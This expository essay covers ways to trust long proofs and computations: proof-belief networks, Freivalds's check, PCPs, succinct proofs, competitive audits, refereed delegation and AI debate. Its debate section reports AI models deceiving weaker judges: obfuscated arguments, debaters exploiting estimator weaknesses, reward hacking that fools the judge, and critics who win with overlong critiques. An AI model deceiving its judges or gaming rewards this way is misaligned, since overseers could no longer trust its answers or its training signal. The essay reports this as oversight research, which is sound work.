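Viteri and DeDeo tried to explain how people can be almost certain of a long proof while slightly doubting every step. They took 48 proofs written in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and turned each into a network in which every claim is a point linked to the claims it rests on, and identical claims share a point. They built four more networks by hand from texts by Euclid, Apollonius and Spinoza and from Wiles's 1995 proof.

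In their model, support runs both ways along a link. *Deductive* support runs from premises to conclusions, and *abductive* support runs backwards, from a plausible consequence to the claims that imply it. For example, when Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead proved that 1 + 1 = 2, nobody became surer of the sum, but the result made their axioms more credible.

The simulation marks each claim as true or false, with a mild initial bias towards true. It then revisits the claims again and again, tending to bring each one into line with its neighbours. The strength of this pull, β, corresponds to an error rate for a single step:

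ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β)).

The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that it is marked true.

When ε is high, belief stays weak. As ε falls past a critical point, roughly 10% in Viteri and DeDeo's plotted examples, belief jumps to near-certainty across the network. Support fades along any single path, but the number of paths between two claims grows with distance, and past the critical point this growth more than makes up for the fading. A simple chain of claims has no such jump. A second path helps even in a small example. At an error rate of 1%, a chain of 20 steps fails 18% of the time. Two independent chains of 10 steps, either of which would be enough, both fail only 0.9% of the time.

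At a 1% error rate, belief in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the 48 proofs. It was 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims. A simple chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error. For Wiles's proof, which has 142 claims, belief was lower, at 94.1%. Viteri and DeDeo attribute this partly to the way people write. Wiles did not mention common lemmas every time he used them, so his network lacks the heavily used claims that connect everything else.

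Balance also matters in the model. If a reader trusts plausibility far more than deduction, or the reverse, certainty can fall.

The model's main weakness is that it adds support together, so a claim with one doubtful premise and several solid neighbours can still receive a high degree of belief. In logic, if a conclusion needs two premises and one is false, the other cannot make up for it. The two short chains help only because either one is enough to support the claim, while most links in a proof connect a claim to something it needs.

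Viteri and DeDeo stress that they are modelling how people come to believe a proof, not whether it is correct. A flawed proof may also have many plausible consequences and so convince people wrongly. They had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. Kempe's proof would be a good test case, since it stood for eleven years and its conclusion was plausible and true. Abductive reasoning rightly supported the theorem, but it gave nobody a reason to recheck the double swap.

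### Belief without a margin

The objection is right that a reader can often trust a theorem without checking every step. Suppose that 10% of an author's proofs contain a serious gap, and that the theorem is true anyway in 80% of those cases. Someone who believes all the author's theorems without checking any proofs will be wrong about only 2% of them. But that figure is not comparable to a risk limit, because this reader catches none of the false theorems, and the error rate stays that low only as long as the author remains as reliable.

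A smaller sample requires a lower bound on the margin, and neither Avigad's strategies nor the network model provides one. A belief of 98.9% does not show whether the proof can withstand two errors or twenty. The error in Kempe's proof would also have been hard to find by sampling, because each of the two swaps is valid when examined alone.

Sometimes the redundancy is easy to count. If a theorem has two complete and separate proofs, the conclusion loses its support only if both contain a fatal error, so the margin is two. Suppose each proof has 500 steps. A random check of the 1,000 steps then has to cover about 777 of them to reach a risk limit of 5%. The second proof is valuable, but sampling from both takes more work than reading one in full, which takes a perfect checker 500 steps and leaves no risk.

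AI-written proofs may have less of this natural redundancy. Much of the early confidence in Wiles's proof came from outside the text, because he had already proved major results and had no known history of serious mistakes. Granville admits that as a referee he does not check every detail when he trusts the authors' technical skill. This is risky even with human authors, and Voevodsky warned that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles correct ones, "is hardly ever checked in detail". How well a proof reads is an even worse guide when AI wrote it. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that polished writing no longer signals a competent author.

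Weatherall and Wolfson go further, claiming that readers can infer nothing about correctness from marks on a page without the human activity that normally produces them. This is too strong for a proof written in Lean, which a machine can check whoever wrote it. It is more convincing for a proof in ordinary prose, where a reader cannot tell whether anyone tried to find a flaw in a lemma before publishing it. The answers in First Proof also tended to give routine parts in full and rush the critical step, the opposite of what Avigad recommends.

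AI-written proofs can still survive errors, and not every slip is as damaging as the wrong sign in OpenAI's October manuscripts. A company could ask its model to prove important lemmas in two ways or test them on examples, and publish the attempts, though two proofs from one model might share a mistake. A sampler still wouldn't know how many errors the result can withstand. For that, somebody has to add redundancy deliberately, for instance by rewriting the proof in a code that spreads any error over most of the text.

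## Rewriting a proof so that one error shows almost everywhere

A mistake in multiplying two large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) can be as hard to spot as a wrong step in a proof. One bad entry among a million makes the answer wrong, so the margin is one, and a random sample of entries will probably miss it. But in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a check that exposes the bad entry with a few random tests. Other computer scientists later did something similar for proofs.

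### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

To get one entry of the product AB, you take a row of A and a column of B, multiply their numbers in pairs and add up the results. If the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, each of the million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, which makes a billion altogether. Suppose somebody has done this work and reports the answer C. Etessami, in *Randomized Algorithms*, describes how to test whether AB = C without repeating the work:

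1. Write down a column r of zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ anywhere, C is wrong.

These steps are cheap because multiplying a matrix by a single column gives only one number per row. Here is a small case in which C has one wrong entry, 51 instead of 50:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     AB = 19 22     C = 19 22
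    3 4         7 8          43 50         43 51
```

There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

If C has one wrong entry, half of the choices of r expose it. Several wrong entries might cancel each other out for some choices of r, but never for more than half. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The course notes *FreivaldsTrick* sort all the possible columns r into pairs that differ only in their jth number. Multiplying D by the two members of a pair gives results whose ith numbers differ by exactly that non-zero entry, so they cannot both be zero. At least one member of every pair therefore exposes the error, and a random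 r does so with a probability of at least 1/2.

Fresh coin tosses make the tests independent, so the probability that k tests all miss the error is at most 1/2^k. A correct C passes every test. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the amounts of computation compare as follows.

| Method | Multiplications | Chance of missing one wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute every entry | 1 billion | None |
| Recompute 950,000 random entries | 950 million | 5% |
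| Five random tests | 15 million | About 3% |
| Twenty random tests | 60 million | Less than one in a million |

The checker still reads everything, since each test uses all three million numbers in A, B and C. It saves work by sampling possible tests instead of entries of C. An error may affect only one of C's million entries, but if C is wrong, at least half of the possible tests fail. With tests as the units, the margin is at least half of all units, and a sample of five is enough.

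### Checking and correcting a program's answers

Freivalds's check works no matter how C was computed. Blum and Kannan (1995) generalized this idea in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A *program checker* tests each answer a program gives, without looking at the code, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. *Efficient checkers for number-theoretic computations* applies this approach to number theory. An answer that passes is almost certainly right, but the next answer needs its own check.

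In one of Blum and Kannan's examples, a program reports that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue to which one was picked, so the program's answer agrees with the coin toss only half the time. A wrong report has a one in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a survey article, compares this kind of test to a blind tasting, in which you convince a friend that two wines differ by naming the one in each glass.

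Checking every answer works especially well against rare faults. In the 1990s Intel sold a Pentium chip whose division circuit lacked five entries in a table. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) puts the error rate at one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions. A tester would need about 27 billion random divisions, by the Rule of Three, for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. A checker can instead multiply each quotient by the divisor and see whether the result is the original number. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building such checkers permanently into hardware and software.

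For some functions, you can even get right answers out of a faulty program. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method, which Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarizes. Suppose a program should multiply its input by a fixed number and give the remainder after division by a prime p, but it is wrong for 1% of inputs. To find the right answer f(x), choose a random y, run the program on x + y and on y, and subtract:

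f(x) = f(x + y) − f(y).

The remainders of x + y and y after division by p are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, so each has a 1% chance of being a bad input. The difference is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even if x itself is a bad input. Repeating this with three different values of y and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of a wrong answer to about 0.1%.

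This *self-correction* works only for functions whose value at any input follows from their values at random inputs. Polynomials have this property. For a quadratic,

f(x) = 3f(x + y) − 3f(x + 2y) + f(x + 3y),

and a polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 random inputs. Matrix multiplication has the property too. A compiler or a payroll program does not, because no equation links its output on one input to its outputs on random others. Ordinary proofs also lack this structure, so somebody has to translate them into algebra first.

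### Why an ordinary false proof can hide its error

The translation begins with a statement in a formal language and a maximum length for its proof. As *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains, a mechanical procedure can turn these into a long list of *constraints*, each of which limits the values of at most three unknown bits. If the statement has a proof within that length, some *assignment* of zeros and ones to all the bits satisfies every constraint, and otherwise every assignment breaks at least one. The assignment now serves as the proof.

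In this form, an error may be hard to find, but it is easy to prove by showing one broken constraint and its three bits. For example, 1,000 constraints on 999 bits could require the first bit to be 1, each later bit to equal the one before it, and the last bit to be 0. No assignment can satisfy them all. But if every bit is 1, only the final constraint fails, and a dishonest author can move the failure anywhere by switching from ones to zeros at another point. A checker who picks constraints at random needs to examine 950 of them to reduce the risk of missing the failure to 5%.

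A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a proof written so that random spot checks are likely to expose an error. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, says that every formal proof can be rewritten this way. *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* (O'Donnell, 2005) states the theorem in terms of a checker who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A true statement has a proof that always passes, while any purported proof of a false statement fails at least half the time. Repeating the check 100 times reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to at most 1 in 2^100.

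In constraint form, the theorem means that every attempt to prove a false statement breaks at least a fixed share of the new constraints, whereas it could have broken only one of the original ones.

The proof's format has to make it impossible to write an error in only one place. Repeating the wrong line throughout the proof is not enough because, as Arora explains in *How NP Got a New Definition*, the proof's author could hand over a version without the repetitions, and that version would still be wrong. Repeating every line equally does not help either. If each of 1,000 lines appears 100 times, the wrong line takes up 100 of 100,000 places, which is still 0.1%.

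### How the Hadamard code spreads an error

The *Hadamard code* does this in a simple way. List every possible set of positions in the assignment. Beside each set, write 1 if the bits in those positions include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For an assignment of three bits, the list has eight entries:

| Positions in the set | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
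| Entries for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entries for 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two assignments differ only in their second bit, but their encodings differ in four of their eight entries, the ones for sets that include position 2. By the same pairing argument as for matrices, the encodings of any two different assignments differ in exactly half their entries, however long the assignments are.

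An author might also submit a list that does not encode any assignment. The checker guards against this with a *linearity test*, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised for testing programs. It chooses two sets at random and forms a third from the positions in exactly one of them. In a genuine encoding, the third set's entry equals the sum of the other two sets' entries, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. In the encoding of 101, for instance, the entries for {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both 1, and the entry for {1, 3} is 0.

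Venkatesan Guruswami proves that if a list differs from every genuine encoding in at least a fraction δ of its entries, it fails a linearity test with probability at least δ. If δ is one tenth, the list passes 29 independent tests less than 5% of the time.

A list with only a few bad entries may well pass, so the checker uses self-correction. To look up the entry for one set, the checker combines that set with a random one, reads the entries for the combination and the random set, and subtracts. Each entry it reads is in a random place, so the author gains nothing by choosing where to put the bad entries.

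The checker still has to find out whether the encoded assignment satisfies the constraints. With some extra bits, every constraint can become an equation that multiplies at most two bits at a time. For example, the condition that z is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1 becomes z − xy = 0. The checker tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If the assignment breaks even one equation in 1,000, the total is wrong for exactly half of the possible outcomes of the tosses.

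Such a total may involve thousands of bits, but the checker does not have to read them. The single bits in it add up to one entry in the first list, the Hadamard encoding. The author supplies a second list that encodes all the products of two bits in the same way. To test whether the lists match, the checker picks two random sets, multiplies their entries from the first list, and compares the result with the matching entry in the second. If the lists encode different assignments, this comparison fails about a quarter of the time, less a small allowance for bad entries.

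### From one constraint to a fixed share

One round of these tests reads 16 bits: six for the linearity tests on the two lists, six for comparing the lists, and four for the equations. If the statement is false, Guruswami's bounds imply that a round fails with probability at least 1/28, whatever the author has written.

In the terms of an election audit, the units are now the possible rounds, and the margin has risen from one constraint to about 3.6% of all units. A checker needs 83 rounds to reach a 5% risk, so it reads 1,328 bits whether the proof has a thousand constraints or a billion. To reach the same risk by sampling the original constraints, it would have to check 950 of the thousand or 950 million of the billion.

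The PCP theorem guarantees only that false statements fail the test, but this construction also exposes a bad proof of a true statement. Lists that pass nearly every round must be close to the encoding of an assignment that satisfies all the constraints, and such an assignment is a complete proof. Someone who had only Kempe's flawed argument for the four-colour theorem could not have produced such lists, even though the theorem is true.

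The checker in the original construction read an estimated million bits to bring the chance of accepting a false statement down to one half, according to Radhakrishnan and Sudan's *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2006). Johan Håstad later reduced this to three bits, although his checker occasionally rejects a correct proof.

The Hadamard code is too long to use on its own. An assignment of 20 bits has about a million sets of positions, and its second list would need 2^400 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Proofs of the PCP theorem therefore use the code only on small pieces of the text.

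Irit Dinur's 2005 proof, which O'Donnell teaches, increases the share of broken constraints in stages. The bits can be drawn as points and the constraints as lines between them. Dinur first makes this network well connected. She then replaces the constraints with new ones, each covering a walk of several steps through the network. Because a walk follows many of the old lines, it is more likely than a single line to include a broken constraint. The new constraints involve much more information, so Dinur uses tests based on the Hadamard code to break them into small constraints again.

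If each stage doubles the share of broken constraints, roughly ten stages are enough for a proof with 1,000 constraints, and twenty for one with a million. Each stage multiplies the length of the proof by a constant. If that constant were eight, ten stages would make the proof about a billion times longer. Other constructions lengthen the proof only by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of its length. In *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005) studied how the length depends on the number of bits the checker reads. At that time, the shortest rewritten proofs required the checker to read somewhat more bits.

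### What a mathematician would gain

All of this applies only to formal proofs. Arora warns journal editors that an author would have to write in a formal system, since computers do not understand English. By 2026 AI models could translate some proofs into Lean, but somebody still had to check that the translation was faithful. Producing a Lean version would be most of the work for the OpenAI manuscripts that lack one. A computer could then check every step, so there would be little reason to sample.

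The PCP theorem reduces the number of places in the proof that the checker looks at, but it may not save time. O'Donnell criticizes enthusiastic accounts that claim it does, because the checker must first do a computation that may take longer than checking the original proof.

The author has to do the rewriting, because a referee would have to go through the whole proof to rewrite it, and the point is to avoid reading it all. The referee does not need to trust the author's encoding, since the tests check that too. But the author has to commit to a text before learning which bits the referee will read, just as election officials have to fix their list of machine readings before the auditors draw a sample.

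No test compares the formal statement with the theorem the author meant to prove. If the two differ, as they reportedly did in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, a correct proof of the wrong statement will pass every round. Somebody has to read the whole statement, which may take a lot of work if the theorem depends on long definitions.

### Succinct proofs of computation

PCPs have been more useful for checking that a computer ran a program correctly. A record of the run is already formal, because each step follows from the one before it by a fixed rule. It may contain billions of steps, and one wrong step can change the output. Without a PCP, anyone who doubted the output would have to run the program again.

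Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali found a way to avoid sending the long rewritten record. The *prover*, who ran the program, computes a short fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint commits the prover to that record, because nobody can feasibly find a different one that matches it. It also determines which bits the prover must reveal. The prover sends the fingerprint, those bits, and evidence that they belong to the record. Together these form a *succinct proof*, which can be tiny compared with the record.

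A risk limit of 5% would be useless here. A cheat could keep changing the false record in private until the fingerprint happened to select harmless bits, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Designers therefore aim to keep the chance that an attempt succeeds to around 1 in 2^100 or lower. At those odds, a cheat making a trillion attempts a second would need about 40 billion years on average.

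Blockchains have driven much of the recent progress. On Ethereum, thousands of computers rerun every new block of transactions, and a new block arrives every 12 seconds. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the network, announced that provers could handle 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on its target hardware. It also warned that the security of many of these systems relied on unproved mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers had recently refuted. It gave developers until the end of 2026 to reach a high level of proven security.

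Proving still takes far more work than running the program. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the investment firm a16z, put the traditional overhead at up to a million times the original computation, and predicted at the end of 2025 that it would fall to about 10,000 times during 2026. At 10,000 times, one second of computing takes almost three hours to prove on the same processor, compared with more than eleven days at a million times. Provers finish in seconds by dividing the work among many graphics cards.

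A succinct proof can protect against somebody misreporting the output of an AI-written program. It does not help with a bug in the code, because it only confirms that the computer ran the code as written.

A mathematician could use a succinct proof to show that a proof assistant had accepted a formal proof. Some succinct proofs reveal nothing about the formal proof they vouch for. If OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory had a formal version, the company could publish the formal statement with a succinct proof, and anyone could confirm that a proof assistant had accepted the formal version while the committee kept the manuscript private.

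## Two rivals who point to the disputed step

A succinct proof lets a referee rely on a single prover who might be lying, but producing one takes the prover an enormous amount of extra work. If two provers give different answers, the referee needs to check only the place where they disagree. The last premise of the case against sampling, that the checker works alone, then no longer holds.

### Two tables of votes

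In *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (2024), Fuller, Pai and Russell designed a *competitive audit* for elections. An advocate for each candidate may examine the paper ballots and submit a table of votes, with one row per ballot. If two tables name different winners, they must disagree on at least one ballot. A computer compares the tables to find such a ballot, the auditor fetches it, and any table that recorded it incorrectly is rejected.

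This works however small the lead is, because the auditor draws only from the disputed ballots instead of searching all the ballots for a wrong reading by chance, and at least one of the two tables is wrong about every disputed ballot. A strict auditor can settle the claims of k rival tables with k − 1 ballots. In the Fountain Valley school board race, an ordinary audit would have needed 21,772 of 23,512 cards, but one card could have decided between two tables.

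Fuller and colleagues prove their results against a powerful adversary, who may write every table except one, choose how the auditors read ambiguous marks, and hide ballots that the auditor asks for. They make these assumptions:

- The paper ballots show what the voters chose, and each ballot has its own identifying number.
- One candidate won, however the auditors read the ambiguous marks.
- At least one table is accurate. In practice, the real winner needs an advocate who takes the trouble to make one.
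- Officials produce the ballots that the auditor requests. If they don't, the audit may end without a result, but an accurate table still prevents it from confirming a loser.

The sample is small because the advocates have already read the ballots. To do this, an advocate may have to count every ballot by hand or scan them all again, and Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that poorer candidates may not be able to afford it. They suggest using the method as an appeal after officials have run an ordinary audit. A candidate who still doubted the result could then pay for a rival table.

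Real tables contain mistakes, so the size of the lead matters again. Suppose there are a million ballots, the true winner leads by 10,000, and the winner's table is wrong about 1,000 ballots. A rival table that names a different winner must differ from it on at least 5,000 ballots, half the lead. The winner's table is therefore right about at least four in five of the disputed ballots.

A single draw might still go against it, so the auditor tests each table with several disputed ballots and rejects the table if more than half of them count against it. By the paper's formula, the chance of failing to confirm the winner is below 4% with nine draws per table, or 18 ballots in all, and about 0.2% with 42 ballots. According to the paper, an ordinary comparison audit for the same lead needs 499 ballots if the auditors find no discrepancies, and about 1,220 if they have to allow for a few.

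The proof requires the lead to be more than four times the error rate of the winner's table. Otherwise the winner's mistakes could account for half of the disputed ballots. In Fountain Valley, the winner's table could then contain only about one wrong card. A narrow lead no longer requires the auditor to read more ballots, but the advocates have to read theirs more accurately.

### Halving a disputed calculation

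Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum applied the same idea to computing and called it *refereed delegation*. A customer pays two servers to run the same program. If they return different answers, a referee looks for the first step where their records differ.

Take a program that starts with 1 and, eight times over, doubles the number and adds one. Server B makes a mistake at step 6:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
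|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Server B | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 129 | 259 | 519 |

The referee sees only the two final answers and asks for three more values from each server:

1. After step 4, both servers report 31, so they part ways later.
2. After step 6, they report 127 and 129, so they part ways at step 5 or 6.
3. After step 5, both report 63, which leaves step 6.

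The referee doubles 63, adds one, gets 127 and rejects server B's answer. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so 20 questions are enough for a million steps. Without a rival, a checker sampling at a 5% risk limit would have to examine 950,000 of those steps.

In a real program, the "value" after each step is the machine's entire memory, so the servers report a short fingerprint of it. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains how the referee can run the disputed step without holding the whole memory. A server supplies the few pieces of memory that the step uses, and the referee checks them against the fingerprint that both servers accepted.

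The parties can also divide the disputed stretch into more than two parts, as in *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling disputes about programs on the Bitcoin network. With 100 parts per round, three rounds are enough to find the disputed step among a million, but each round requires 99 fingerprints instead of one.

The referee needs only one honest server and doesn't have to know which one it is. An honest server always reports the true value, so any value the two servers agree on must be true. The search always keeps a stretch of steps where the servers agree on the value at the start and disagree on the value at the end. The last remaining step therefore starts from a true value, and running it shows that the honest server is right. The other server can report any values it likes in between, but this only changes the step at which the referee catches it.

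If both servers make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer and the search for the disputed step never starts. Customers accept that risk because the check takes much less computation. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), these protocols are simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover, and a company already uses one commercially.

### AI debate and the flaw that nobody can find

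Most arguments have no step-by-step record that two parties can compare. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second AI picks a claim to attack, and the first breaks that claim down further. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human judge can decide.

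*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the opponent disputes a single call to a software library. In the end, the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use.

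Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard problems this way, but they assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. The honest server in refereed delegation can always find the wrong step, because it has the correct value for every step.

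Beth Barnes described the difficulty in *Debate update* (2020), after a series of debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

For example, let x be the product of two enormous secret prime numbers. A quick test shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater splits those numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

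Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The opponent knows this, but finding out which one would require factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The opponent can only guess a range, which the debater then splits into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the false claim every time is one in a million. The opponent no longer helps, because it is drawing one unit at random from a work with a margin of one.

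In this example, the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but other questions may have no separate argument that a person can follow. The judge also cannot simply accept the complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by designing *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the first debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater with modest computing power can then beat an opponent with far more. For a program, though, the first debater must explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in that form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning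 is short.

### How the margin returns as stability

*Prover-estimator debate*, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. The *prover* breaks a claim into a few subclaims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination of them is.
3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high or too low.
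4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges what is left.

The prover scores by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong. Each prediction is checked against the estimator's figures in the next round, except the last, which is checked against the human's verdict.

For the ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that x is not prime. To score well against these estimates, the prover would have to know where the factor is. A prover who doesn't know will probably choose a true claim. The estimator gave that claim a 90% chance of being true, so the prover gains very little from the error of ten percentage points, and the estimator wins if neither side can find the flaw.

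Unfortunately, an estimator could attack a correct argument the same way, by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. For a number ρ (rho), an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being misjudged.

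If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being the only false one, so the conclusion is certain to fail.

The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them, 400 out of 600, do. About 100 of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4.

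In both examples, ρ equals one divided by the margin, where the margin is a share of the supporting subclaims. Suppose q subclaims support a conclusion and m of them must be wrong to overturn it. If each is wrong with probability ε, then q × ε are wrong on average, so m or more can be wrong at most a fraction q × ε / m of the time. This makes ρ equal to q/m, so a small ρ requires a wide margin.

The paper also shows that the number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Suppose every claim has nine subclaims and there are four levels, which makes 6,561 claims at the bottom. If each claim needs all nine of its subclaims, ρ^d is 9^4, also 6,561, and debate saves nothing over checking every claim. If three of the nine have to be wrong before a claim fails, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is 81.

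An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without stability, at least on average, but an honest prover may lose with a correct argument if that argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may generally be unstable. They propose that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

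Their own main theorem was wrong at first. An early version defined stability by how likely a subclaim was given the answers to others, and the proof failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, repaired it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The repaired theorem holds, but with a different definition of the arguments it covers.

The theory also assumes that training leads both sides to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI models on prover-estimator debate, and the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information.

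### What debate experiments have measured

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge. Both scored the judge's verdict on a final answer, which is easier to measure than whether the critic found the one bad step in a long argument.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judge by averaging its performance on correct answers with its performance on incorrect ones.

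In three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. For example, the critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. Those critics were about as likely as the judge to mistake a wrong answer for a right one, and the judges did less checking themselves once they had a critic's opinion to read. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

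In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

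The critics also learned to mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left critics less room to explain a subtle error. The judge was asked only to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with a fatal gap in its reasoning could still earn a full reward if its answer was right.

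*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has a stricter rule for critics, who must support every criticism with a *witness* that a judge with limited time can check, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. The rule makes it harder to win by sheer length, but it cannot help with an obfuscated argument, because an opponent who can't locate the flaw usually has no witness to offer.

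The more often a critic finds the errors that exist, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose again that a source puts a fatal error in one proof in five. If the critic would find such an error nine times in ten, finding none lowers the chance that the proof is ruined from 20% to about 2.4%. A critic that finds only half of such errors is no more reassuring than a reader who checks a random half of the steps. To measure how often a critic finds errors in long proofs, researchers could plant single errors in correct proofs and count how often the critic points to the step with the error.

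## Checking every step by machine: the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A critic can overlook the one bad step in a long proof. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so quickly that sampling would save almost no time. But a proof assistant is also a program and can contain errors itself. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Mathematicians took up proof assistants partly because human referees could not fully check some proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check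 it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats proofs as a kind of program. Every value in a program has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a function accepts only values of the right type. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

Suppose that f proves "if P, then Q", g proves "if Q, then R", and p proves P. Then g(f(p)) should be a proof of R, and Lean checks it like this:

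1. The function f needs a proof of P, and p is one.
2. So f(p) is a proof of Q, which is what g needs.
3. So g(f(p)) is a proof of R.

If the author had written f(g(p)) by mistake, the check would fail immediately, because g needs a proof of Q and p proves only P. A wrong sign fails for the same reason, since "x is greater than 0" and "x is less than 0" are different types and a proof of one can't be used where the argument needs the other.

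Real proofs contain too many of these small steps to write by hand. A mathematician or an AI model writes short commands, and Lean's automation expands them into a complete proof. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks every step of the result. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A wrong step should fail whether a careful expert or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

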